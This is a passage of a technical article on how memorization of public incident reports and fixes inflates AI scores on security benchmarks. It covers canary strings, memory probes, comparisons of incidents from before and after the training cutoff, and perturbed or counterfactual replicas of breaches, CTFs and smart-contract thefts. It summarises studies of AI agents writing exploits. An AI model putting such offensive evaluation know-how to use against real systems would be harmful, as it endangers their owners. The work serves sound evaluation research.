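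Before training, a developer can search the data for a canary string and drop every document that contains it. After training, anyone can ask the model for the string. If the model reproduces it without internet access, its training data must have included at least one document containing it.

A model may memorize the marker imperfectly, so *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, checks a model's output for the exact string and then for near matches. It measures the difference by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other and dividing by the length. Only the last six characters of the benchmark's 28-character marker are arbitrary. The rest are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed this predictable part would match 79% of the string, so the threshold for a near match has to be well above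 that.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that filtering by canary string works only if developers do it. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. The post also says that Google chooses to remove benchmark text by other methods instead of filtering by canary string.

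These reproductions don't prove that a model was trained on BIG-bench tasks. Some later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own markers, and it also appeared in blog posts about AI evaluation, so a model could have learned it from one of those posts. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the tasks, because a developer can filter out every marked page while keeping unmarked copies.

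For incident-based scenarios, a more basic limit is that the canary marks only the benchmark's files, and the attack was public before those files existed. GAO published its report on Equifax in 2018, years before Singer and colleagues built MHBench, so the report could not have contained a marker for their replica. The news stories, conference talks and lecture notes that retold the breach would not contain one either. A developer could therefore remove every marked file and still train on full accounts of the breach.

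Happe and Cito recommend canaries in both a testbed and its documentation. These canaries would help keep the replica's layout, planted passwords and official solution out of training data, but not the flaw, the exploit or the order of steps if a postmortem has already revealed them.

### EVMbench: exposure inferred from dates

The same limit came up in a dispute over EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026. The benchmark measures how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, most of them from public bug-finding contests in 2024 and 2025. Its makers cut off web access during the test and added a canary string.

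In March 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) published a critical review that compared the dates of the audits with the models' training cutoffs, which it gave as May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Many of the audit reports were public before those cutoffs, so OpenZeppelin concluded that the models had probably seen them in training, though it did not run a memory probe. It added that the canary could help only future models and did nothing about reports already in circulation.

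This is a reasonable inference, but it shows only that the models could have seen the reports. A developer may not have collected a particular report, or the model may have retained little of it. OpenZeppelin says that exposure would not necessarily let a model identify a flaw immediately, and it does not estimate how much the scores would fall without that exposure.

OpenZeppelin then examined audits from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have memorized. It concluded that four entries the benchmark listed as serious flaws could not be exploited. According to one entry, an attacker could cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. OpenZeppelin points out that the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the contract rejects the second.

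These errors complicate any comparison between old and new tasks. A model loses credit when it correctly finds no flaw in a contract that the benchmark wrongly labels as flawed. If a larger share of the newer entries is wrong, scores on them will be lower, and an evaluator could mistake the drop for a sign that the model had memorized the older ones.

OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the matter. It sells security audits, and its review ends by mentioning its work on AI security tools and inviting potential customers to get in touch. The dispute over one of the four entries also depends on code from OpenZeppelin's software library. But readers can check the audit dates and the contracts' code themselves.

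### SWE-bench Verified: models that recalled the fix

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the closest parallel in which someone did probe the models' memory. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug description and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. As with benchmarks that rebuild a documented breach, the answers were public before the benchmark existed.

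OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. It gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, tests and original human fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get information about the task out of the other model, and could change its approach after each response. A separate model judged how much new, task-specific detail each response contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

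All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task number, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the bug description and the full fix, including the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 received part of a bug description, which mentioned missing usernames but not missing passwords. It wrote the exact condition that the human programmer had added, which covered both.

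The Claude example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment and the four lines of code beneath it, which the fix had deleted. Those lines were in the public project before the fix, and GPT-5's question described what the fix was meant to stop. The answer therefore shows that Opus 4.5 had memorized the project's code, but the model could have worked out the rest from the question. Evaluators of rebuilt breaches face the same ambiguity when a model recalls details of a vulnerable product, because the model may have learned them from the product's manual without having seen the postmortem.

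OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish the share of the 500 tasks on which each model showed strong signs of recall, so its examples do not show how widespread the exposure was. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same probe found fewer and milder cases. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

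OpenAI also reports evidence that exposure changed results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve with the information supplied. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not clearly specified in the bug description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1. Without that memorized information, the model would probably have failed, and a very skilled programmer might have too.

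### From exposure to inflation

Such cases link exposure to the score for individual tasks, but the share of exposed tasks does not show how much exposure inflated the score overall. In the earlier example, where 3 breaches out of 20 inflated the score, the model might have read accounts of all 20 or only of those 3. Shihab and colleagues also distinguish the fraction of items exposed from the inflation of the score.

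Exposure can also raise scores on tasks the model never saw. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, together with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the half used in training and the half held out. When they instead mixed in reworded questions at 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, scores on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, so the models had learned something specific to the benchmark.

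Such a gain is harder to interpret for breaches. A model that reads many postmortems and gets better at attacking an unfamiliar network has learned a real skill. If it improves only on networks built by the same benchmark maker, it has probably learned the maker's habits, such as leaving passwords in a settings file.

*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) studied exposure and scores together in tests of vulnerability detection. Its framework looks for near-duplicates between training and test records, gives suspect training records less weight, and then applies statistical tests to the models' outputs. Across five experiments, overlap raised scores, and the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap. This is direct evidence of score inflation in security data. The only figure in the abstract, a lead of more than 13 percentage points, does not estimate that inflation because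 it compares a classical machine-learning system with a group of five neural networks.

Detecting or classifying a vulnerability is also a much shorter task than breaking into a network. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), earlier researchers mostly measured the effect of exposure on tests with a fixed choice of answers. The effect may differ when a model has to produce the answer itself.

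Exposure matters most when the remembered text is the whole answer. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a finding by the research group Transluce that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken CTF tasks with memorized answers. But in a rebuilt breach, the model still has to carry out the attack. An evaluator has to compare scores to find out how much exposure helped, for example on incidents from before and after the training cutoff.

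## Comparing incidents from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have learned from a postmortem that nobody had written when its developer collected the training data. Evaluators can use this to measure the effect of recall on the score itself, without seeing the training data or the token probabilities. They sort a benchmark's incidents by date, score the model separately on each side of its training cutoff, and subtract:

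gap = success rate before the cutoff − success rate after it

Suppose a model breaks into 30 of 50 networks (60%) rebuilt from breaches before its training cutoff, and 24 of 50 (48%) rebuilt from later breaches. If both groups are equally hard, the gap of 12 percentage points is an estimate of how much recall inflated the score on the older breaches. Recall would have raised the overall score across all 100 networks by only 6 points, because it could help with only half of them.

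Most researchers who have made this comparison used smart contract thefts or catalogued software flaws, so their numbers apply only partly to reconstructed breaches.

### Thefts from smart contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model gets the contract's source code and an hour to find the flaw and write an exploit, which must make a profit on a copy of the blockchain. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 (51.1%). To control for contamination, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves exploited after 1 March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these (about 56%).

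The higher rate on the later contracts does not rule out inflation, because these figures cannot measure it. The 405 contracts include the 34 later ones. Without them, the ten models exploited 188 of 371 (50.7%), since the other seven models exploited no later contract that the leading three had missed. A bigger problem is that a pooled rate counts a contract as solved if any model succeeds in any attempt. If nine models remember an exploit and the tenth works it out, the contract would count as solved even if the nine had failed. Recall could therefore inflate nine models' scores without changing the pooled rate.

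Measuring inflation requires the same model's success rates on incidents from before and after the cutoff. Xiao and colleagues single out one such rate, Opus 4.5's 65% (13 of 20) on contracts that thieves exploited after 1 June 2025. The 95% interval is about 41% to 85%.

A correction to Xiao and colleagues' results allows a rough comparison for Opus 4.5. Gizmodo reported that the model had a cutoff of March 2025 and exploited half of the 34 later contracts, but Xiao and colleagues now give its cutoff as June 2025. If both sets of results come from the same runs, Opus 4.5 exploited 17 of the 34 contracts, including 13 of the 20 newest and 4 of the 14 from March to May, which it might have read about. Its success rate was lower on the older contracts, whereas contamination would have raised it, though with so few contracts the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

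Comparing stolen dollars instead of success rates would not help, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the money that models took from the later group. Moving one of them across the cutoff could reverse the result.

The later contracts are more useful for tracking skill over time. Xiao and colleagues report that success on them rose from 2% to about 56% across models released within a year. Memorization can't easily explain that rise, because the thefts happened after the models' stated cutoffs.

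In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues ran an updated version of the benchmark with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model they tested (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. It did not need reports of these thefts to exploit the contracts. Such reports could still have helped without much effect on the score, because each model had eight attempts per contract. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight. If recall raised that model's single-attempt rate from 50% to 100%, its score on this test would barely change.

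### A larger gap when the model must find the flaw

Huang and colleagues report individual models' success rates on thefts from before 2025 and from 2025 or later. Of the 541 thefts in CyberChainBench, 455 are in the earlier group and 86 in the later one. When the models had to find the flaw, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell from 36.3% on the earlier thefts to 20.9% on the later ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 39.1% to 26.7%. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the gap is about 6 to 25 percentage points for Opus 4.7 and 2 to 23 for Gemini.

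The gaps were much smaller, at 2 to 6 points, when Huang and colleagues named the type of flaw and the faulty function and asked for an exploit or a repair. For exploits, the score is the model's profit as a share of the original attacker's, capped at 100%. Opus 4.7 averaged 44.9% on thefts from before the cutoff and 38.8% on later ones. They ran this test on only 200 of the thefts, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

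They suggest that the models had read about the earlier thefts, which are discussed more widely in blog posts, audit reports and exploit repositories. A model that remembers a report could name the flaw from memory alone, but it would still have to write working code to produce an exploit.

This is the best evidence in any of these studies that recall raises scores, but a difference in difficulty could produce the same pattern. If the flaws behind the newer thefts are harder to spot, perhaps because auditors now catch the obvious ones, detection scores would fall. Exploit scores might hardly change, because the researchers had already told the model where to look.

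*EvoPoC* (2026) took the opposite approach and looked for successes that recall could not explain. Its system gives a model general knowledge drawn from past attacks and prompts it to exploit a contract. GPT-5 exploited all four contracts whose flaws became public after its stated cutoff when it had this help, and none of them without it. The paper concludes that memorization did not drive these results. That is reasonable for the four contracts, but they are little evidence of how much recall contributed to the other successes. More informatively, GPT-5 exploited none of 88 contracts without the system's help, so whatever it had memorized about those thefts was not enough to produce a working exploit.

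### Flaws in open-source software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale, using 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. A model gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. The researchers sorted the flaws by disclosure date and compared four models' success rates. The intervals below are calculated from their counts.

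| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | −0.6 (−9 to +5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | +4.1 (−1 to +7) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | −0.2 (−7 to +4) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | −0.4 (−5 to +2) |

Wang and colleagues tested each gap with Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. The p-values ranged from 0.13 to 0.87, and a second test gave similar results. The researchers concluded that contamination had limited impact.

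The intervals span only a few points, but they are wide relative to these models' very low scores. GPT-4.1's gap of 4 points is 42% of its score on the older flaws, and the upper end of its interval, 7 points, would be three-quarters of that score. The four comparisons are also not fully independent, because the models faced largely the same later flaws.

A separate experiment gives some support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion. When they withheld the description, so that remembering the flaw would have helped most, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. It reproduced the same share of the later ones (5 of 142), but with so few successes, the true rate on later flaws could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

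*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating exploits. The paper's system, K-REPRO, gives a model the patch that fixed a flaw, and the model must write a program that crashes the unpatched kernel, without internet access. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded on 34 of the 58 flaws (58.6%) patched before its training cutoff of 30 September 2024 and 22 of the 42 (52.4%) patched later. GPT-5.1 Codex, with a lower reasoning setting, succeeded on 28 of the 58 (48.3%) and 19 of the 42 (45.2%).

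Neither gap was statistically significant (p = 0.55 and p = 0.84). But the 95% interval for Codex Max's 6-point gap runs from about −13 to +26, so the results are compatible both with no inflation and with recall accounting for more than a third of the model's score on the older flaws.

Pu and colleagues checked whether incidents from before or after the cutoff were harder. Flaws that depend on the exact timing of events are difficult to reproduce, and Codex Max succeeded on only 29% of them, against 64% of the others. These flaws made up about 24% of each group, and the main kinds of memory error were also similarly common in both. A large difference in difficulty is therefore less likely, though the groups could still differ in ways that were not measured.

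They also looked at successes on the first program the model compiled, since a model that remembers an exploit should need fewer corrections. The two models had 16 such successes between them, and 6 (38%) involved flaws from after the cutoff. Such flaws make up 42% of the benchmark, so first-try successes were hardly more common on older flaws.

The model gets a lot of information about the flaw in both Wang and colleagues' main test and K-REPRO, so a small gap there is weak evidence about whether models remember which flaw a target has. This may be why Huang and colleagues found a larger gap in detection than anyone has found in these tests.

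Another kernel benchmark has too few recent flaws for a strong comparison. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 40 Linux and Windows flaws to test whether models can gain precise control over a kernel, for example by writing a chosen value to a chosen address. Only four of the flaws have catalogue numbers from 2025. The researchers tested 11 pairings of a model with agent software, each with and without a sample program that triggers the flaw, so those four flaws yield 88 results. The sample is still only four flaws, and the researchers warn against treating repeated results on the same tasks as independent.

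### The closest test to a rebuilt breach

Using scenarios built from real incidents, Yang and colleagues found that models did not perform consistently better across the stages of an attack when tasks involved vulnerabilities from before their training cutoff. They infer that exposure to public vulnerability information had only a limited effect on their results.

This finding is the most relevant to breach replicas, but it is weak evidence. The benchmark's 346 tasks come from only 12 environments, and tasks from the same environment are likely to succeed or fail together. Yang and colleagues also divided the tasks by the date of the vulnerability, not of the breach. A model's training data could include a flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue but no account of how intruders used the flaw against a particular victim.

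One scenario included a zero-day, a flaw that nobody had yet made public. None of the nine models identified it. At that stage of the test, the models were writing search queries for a program to run on the web, and a search could not find a flaw with no public record. The failure therefore shows the limits of looking up known vulnerabilities and may have had little to do with the models' memory.

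### How many incidents the comparison needs

Small samples weaken this comparison just as they weaken tests of exposure, so "no significant difference" may mean only that a study was too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a power calculation gives the number of incidents that a study needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of incidents in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates before and after the cutoff. For a fall from 55% to 45%, n = 7.85 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 incidents per group. Halving the gap to 5 points raises n to nearly 1,600.

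K-REPRO had 58 flaws on one side of the training cutoff and 42 on the other. If recall had inflated the score on the older flaws by 10 points, a study of that size would have detected it only about one time in six. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more. With ten rebuilt breaches on each side, the gap would have to be roughly 53 points, such as a fall from 77% to 23%.

Both groups need to be large for the comparison to be precise. CyberGym has more than 1,300 older flaws for each of the four models, but almost all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the 88 to 142 later ones, so adding another thousand older flaws would hardly narrow the intervals. Evaluators can get more later incidents only by waiting for new ones to happen and for somebody to describe them.

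Averaging over several runs of each task helps a little because results vary between runs, but it doesn't make 42 flaws any more representative of all new flaws. When Pu and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, 18 of the 100 flaws changed from success to failure or the reverse. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on their Linux tasks with a sample program supplied, and it solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 each time.

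A study that finds no significant gap should therefore report the largest inflation its results allow. For K-REPRO that is about 26 points, which is more useful to anyone relying on the score than a p-value of 0.55.

### What else changes at the cutoff

Even with a very large sample, the comparison measures inflation correctly only if the later incidents are absent from the training data and do not differ from the earlier ones in any other relevant way.

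Cutoff dates are often uncertain. Xiao and colleagues changed their cutoff date for Opus 4.5 by three months. *EvoPoC* gives GPT-5's cutoff as May 2024, whereas Xiao and colleagues counted only thefts after 1 March 2025 as later than GPT-5's cutoff. Huang and colleagues treat every theft from January 2025 on as newer than all their models' training data. That boundary looks too early for Opus 4.7, since Xiao and colleagues place the cutoff of the older Opus 4.5 in June 2025.

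Such errors usually make the gap too small, because they put incidents from the training data into the supposedly unseen group. If recall inflates scores by 15 points and 40% of the "later" incidents were in the training data, the expected gap is 9 points. If recall caused Opus 4.7's 15-point gap in finding flaws, that gap could therefore understate the effect of recall.

A developer may also collect most of a model's training text by the stated cutoff and later train it on newer material, such as recent hacking tasks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that even their later group carries some risk of contamination, because smart-contract exploits are so public. Incidents that happen after a model's release are safer to test on, provided the developer has not updated the model and it cannot search the web. For example, in Xiao and colleagues' sweep of contracts with no known flaw, a model found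 a flaw four days before a thief used it.

The date of an incident can also differ from the date of the account that would help a model repeat it. GAO's chronology of the 2017 Equifax breach came out in 2018, so training data that ended in December 2017 could include news stories about the breach but not that report. An evaluator who sorted by breach date would still count the incident as fully exposed. K-REPRO has a similar problem, because Pu and colleagues sorted flaws by patch date, while KernelCTF publishes write-ups and exploit code after a waiting period. For some flaws patched in the summer of 2024, the exploit may not have been public by the September cutoff, and counting these flaws as exposed also shrinks the gap.

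Sometimes the useful information was public long before the incident. The code of a smart contract is on the blockchain from the day its owner deploys it, and flawed Linux code can be public for years before anybody notices the flaw. A model may know that code well without having read about an attack on it. This could raise its scores on incidents from both before and after the cutoff, so subtracting one score from the other would remove much of the effect.

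Repeated flaws are harder to deal with. Developers copy one another's smart contracts, so a new theft may use a flaw that an old report already explains. In a company breach, the intruders often use a flaw that has been in the CVE catalogue for months. An evaluator who rebuilds a breach would therefore need the dates on which the flaw, a working exploit, and a description of the intruders' route through the network each became public. A model with a cutoff between the first and last of these dates could remember how to break in but not the route the intruders took afterwards.

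Newer incidents may be harder or easier than older ones. Defenders may have removed the easiest flaws, which would lower later scores and make the earlier ones look inflated. Newer incidents may instead involve simpler mistakes, which would hide inflation. The way researchers collect incidents can also change. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of their flaws from an existing collection that ended in July 2024, then gathered 139 newer ones themselves. The group dated after GPT-4.1's cutoff has 142 flaws, so almost all of it comes from the newer batch. Any difference between the two batches would look like an effect of the cutoff, as would errors in the newest tasks, such as those OpenZeppelin found in EVMbench.

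### Using a second model to cancel out difficulty

Evaluators can estimate the change in difficulty by testing a model with an earlier cutoff on the same incidents. In a hypothetical example, Model A has a cutoff of June 2024 and Model B a cutoff of June 2025. Both attempt 100 incidents from the year between the cutoffs and 100 from after June 2025.

| | July 2024 to June 2025 | After June 2025 |
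|---|---|---|
| Model A (cutoff June 2024) | 30% | 24% |
| Model B (cutoff June 2025) | 52% | 36% |

Model B's score falls by 16 points at its cutoff, which might suggest 16 points of inflation. But Model A had seen none of the incidents in either period, and its score also falls, by 6 points. Recall cannot explain that fall, so the newer incidents are probably harder. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of Model B's inflation:

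inflation = (52 − 36) − (30 − 24) = 10 points

Model B's greater skill raises both of its scores, so the subtraction removes that advantage from the result. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The calculation assumes that harder incidents lower both models' scores by the same number of points, but they might instead lower them by the same proportion. Model A's score fell by a fifth, from 30% to 24%. If Model B's score without recall also fell by a fifth, to 36%, it started at 45%, and its inflation would be 52 − 45 = 7 points. The equal-points assumption fails badly when one model is near 0% or 100%, so Mythos Preview's perfect score would be of little use here. The comparison works better with two models of similar strength.

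The method also needs more data than a simple comparison, because all four rates are uncertain. With 100 incidents in each period, the margin of error around the 10 points would be about 18 points. In practice it would be somewhat smaller, because both models attempt the same incidents and tend to fail on the same ones.

Existing CyberGym results could support a small version of this test, because 54 of the benchmark's flaws became public after GPT-4.1's cutoff but before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Wang and colleagues would need to compare the two models on those flaws and on the 88 newer ones. At success rates near 10%, though, each model would solve only about five of the 54.

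In SCONE-bench, the equivalent group is the 14 contracts from March to May 2025. Opus 4.5's training data may include information about them, but the training data for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 should not, going by their stated cutoffs. Opus 4.5 apparently did much better on the 20 contracts from June onwards than on these 14. If Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 improved by a similar amount, the newer contracts were probably easier. If they did not improve, or did worse, Opus 4.5's improvement would be hard to explain by easier contracts and even harder to explain by recall.

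## Changing the scenario to see whether the score falls

Comparing incidents by date requires many breaches that happened after the model's training cutoff, and evaluators seldom have enough. They can instead test the model on the same breach twice, once as documented and once with details changed so that the published account no longer fits. Researchers call this change a perturbation. If both versions require the same skill, a model that works out the attack should score equally well on both, while one that relies on memory should score lower on the changed version.

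drop = success rate on the original version − success rate on the changed version

The drop in score equals the inflation from contamination only if the change makes everything the model remembers about the incident useless and doesn't make the task harder. It is hard to meet both conditions. Renaming a company adds no difficulty but leaves most of the postmortem usable. Redesigning the network makes more of the postmortem useless but may also make the attack harder.

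Researchers have mostly tried this on CTFs, smart contracts and single programs, not on rebuilt breaches.

### What an evaluator can change

The table runs from shallow changes to deep ones, using the Harrow Freight scenario.

| Change | Example in the Harrow replica | Memory that stops helping | Memory that still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | A new company name, new machine names and a new planted string | The final answer, and the name as a cue | Flaw, exploit and order of steps |
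| Network layout | The backup password moves from the settings file to an employee's computer | Where to look after getting in | Flaw and exploit |
| Vulnerable component | A different product, with a flaw that is equally hard to find and exploit | Flaw and exploit | Order of steps after getting in |
| Order of steps | The backup server accepts logins only from the mail server, so the intruder must take over the mail server first | The route through the network | Flaw and exploit |
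| Target | The intruder must take over the system that schedules lorries instead of copying payroll records | The end of the route and the final answer | Flaw, exploit and early steps |

An evaluator can find out which remembered details affected the model's score by changing one part of the scenario at a time, such as only the flaw or only the layout of the Equifax replica.

Surface changes are simple enough to automate. Wan (2026), in *VAST*, describes a program that builds attack scenarios from public vulnerability records and changes their surface details at each restart. Wan calls this "a mitigation, not proof of contamination resistance", which is fair because the underlying vulnerability stays the same.

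### Rewriting hacking puzzles

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, run at Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers' tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a Python program without changing what it does. They took 16 challenges from two public sets, Cybench and InterCode, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. They ran 13 model configurations, built on nine models from 2025, five times on every version, which gave 1,040 attempts for each type of change.

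| Version | Success rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% |
| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% |
| Redundant conditionals added | 95.1% | 93.0–97.2% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% | 85.4–91.5% |
| Loops, conditionals, functions and comments added together | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2% |
| Renaming plus the combined insertions | 55.7% | 50.3–61.1% |
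| Heavy obfuscation | 28.4% | 22.8–33.9% |

Renaming made almost no difference, but the models could still have been using memory. In a challenge called Dynastic, the program encrypts a message by shifting each letter according to its position, and the solver has to shift the letters back. A model that learned this method from a write-up can use it whatever the variables are called. Evolve-CTF also changes only the code, so a model could still recognize the challenge from the task's prompt.

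The experiment was unlikely to detect inflated scores in any case, because Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that strong models already solved reliably. Many of these are simple, such as removing a line that makes the program exit early, and the models could probably solve them without having memorized them.

The obfuscation tool renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code, so a model has to unpack the program before it can read it. The 70-point fall seems to come from this added difficulty. Across all the versions, 97.9% of failures happened because the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it submitted wrong flags. In one failed attempt, a DeepSeek model made a syntax error in its unpacking script and used much of its token limit before it got the script right. In another attempt, the script worked and the model then solved the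 challenge fairly easily.

Recall would have protected a model from much of this, because the rewriting preserves the flag and a model that had memorized it could have submitted it without reading any code. Three of the 16 challenges only require running a script, and the models solved nearly all versions of these. Assuming they solved them every time, they succeeded in only about 12% of attempts at obfuscated versions of the other 13. Either they remembered few of the flags or they did not submit the ones they remembered.

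*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took challenges from NYU CTF Bench and picoCTF, a competition for students, and changed only their names or the wording of their descriptions. It also asked each model for the flags without giving it any files. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF challenges, while no model produced one for NYU CTF Bench.

Changing a challenge's name or description lowered success by at most 5 points on picoCTF and by 8 to 30 points on NYU CTF Bench. If models were relying on memorized flags, the drop should have been larger on picoCTF.

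Chance may explain much of this fall. Benkraouda and colleagues retested each model only on challenges it had already solved in a single attempt, so every model started at 100%. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each challenge in a hard group, its score on the ones it solved will fall from 100% to about 75% when it is retested, even if the challenges stay the same. The effect is small on easy challenges, which a model solves nearly every time, and picoCTF is the easier set. Rerunning the original challenges would have shown how much of the fall was due to the new wording.

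*AgentXploit* (2026) describes a better design, which runs the original and changed versions of each task under the same conditions and compares them in pairs. The tasks were 20 attacks on software for building AI agents. The changed versions renamed functions and variables, removed comments and moved the relevant file. Of 60 pairs of runs, 39 succeeded on both versions, 15 failed on both, 4 succeeded only on the original and 2 only on the changed version.

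Success therefore fell from 71.7% to 68.3%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.69). Because the runs are paired, the 95% interval for the drop, about −5 to +11 percentage points, is half as wide as it would be for two separate groups of 60 runs. However, it is somewhat too narrow, because the 60 pairs are repeated runs of only 20 tasks.

### Rewriting real vulnerable software

Two studies rewrote software with catalogued vulnerabilities. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) were looking for a way to protect code from AI attackers. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, they reorganized programs from CyberGym as developers often do, for example by moving repeated code into a shared function. The models had to crash each program without a description of the flaw. The average success rate across nine pairings of a model with agent software fell from 32.8%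 to 19.1%.

Recall seems a natural explanation for the fall in scores, because the flaw and the program's behavior had not changed, but it can explain the fall only if the models needed the familiar code to recognize the flaw. Zhu and colleagues checked that the original crashing input still worked on the rewritten programs, so a model that had memorized the input could still have used it.

Zhu and colleagues also applied four of the rewrites in reverse, for example by copying shared functions back into the places that use them. This also lowered success. If one way of organizing the code were harder to read, the reverse change should have helped. This would make sense if the models had memorized the exact published code.

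The score could also fall because the original versions happened to be unusually easy. Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that one strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved within 20 minutes in their original form. Almost any change to an unusually easy version is likely to make it harder.

Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped with a wrong input in 80% of the failed runs they examined. Quadrupling its budget still left it about 20 points below its score on the original code. Unlike in Evolve-CTF, then, the models had not simply run out of time.

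Which model writes the changes may also matter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote them and was also one of the models tested. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular if the model that writes it shares biases with the model that takes it, and recommends using a variety of models.

In another study, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), copying almost disappeared while a comparable score stayed the same. The study tested repairs instead of attacks. It began with SEC-bench, a set of 300 public vulnerabilities, where a repair passes if the input that originally crashed the program no longer does so. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. By the study's own measure of similarity, 22.0% of its repairs were near-copies of the developers' repairs. The average share of near-copies for three agents was 25%.

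They then moved 213 old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the software and rewrote the code around each flaw so that the historical repair no longer fit. Near-copies of that repair fell to almost zero, but Codex still stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks.

The two sets contain different tasks, and stopping one crash is an easy standard to meet. When Shen and colleagues also checked for related crashes and damage to normal functions, Codex solved only 59.2%. Near-copies may also not come from memory, since two programmers may add the same missing check. Even so, the comparison suggests that Codex could have written many of the near-copies without remembering the originals.

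### The counterfactual replica

Evaluators can also make the published account misleading by building a counterfactual replica, in which they patch the documented weakness and leave a different way in. Harrow's upload page would reject programs, but an old remote-login service on the same server would accept a default password. A model that followed the postmortem would upload its fake invoice and fail, but one that explored the server could find the login service.

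One failed upload would be weak evidence of recall, because a competent attacker who recognizes the product will also try its best-known flaw. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept trying variations of the upload after several rejections, or reported using the upload flaw when it had not worked. The evaluator also has to decide which version number the server displays. If the server displays the patched version, a careful model has a good reason to skip the old flaw, so the test provides much less evidence about recall.

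The new way in should be as hard to find and use as the old one. The evaluator could check this by running both versions with a model whose training data ends before the breach. That model can't have learned about the incident in training, so if the versions are equally hard, it should succeed about equally often on each.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Copying*, ran a close equivalent with smart contracts. They rebuilt 203 public thefts and audit findings as local test contracts. They kept each flaw but changed what an attacker must do to reach it, for example by requiring registration before a deposit. They accepted a changed contract only if it passed four checks:

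- The documented attack failed because of the new requirement.
- An adapted attack succeeded, and failed again once the flaw was repaired.
- Undoing the change made the documented attack work again.
- Normal transactions still worked.

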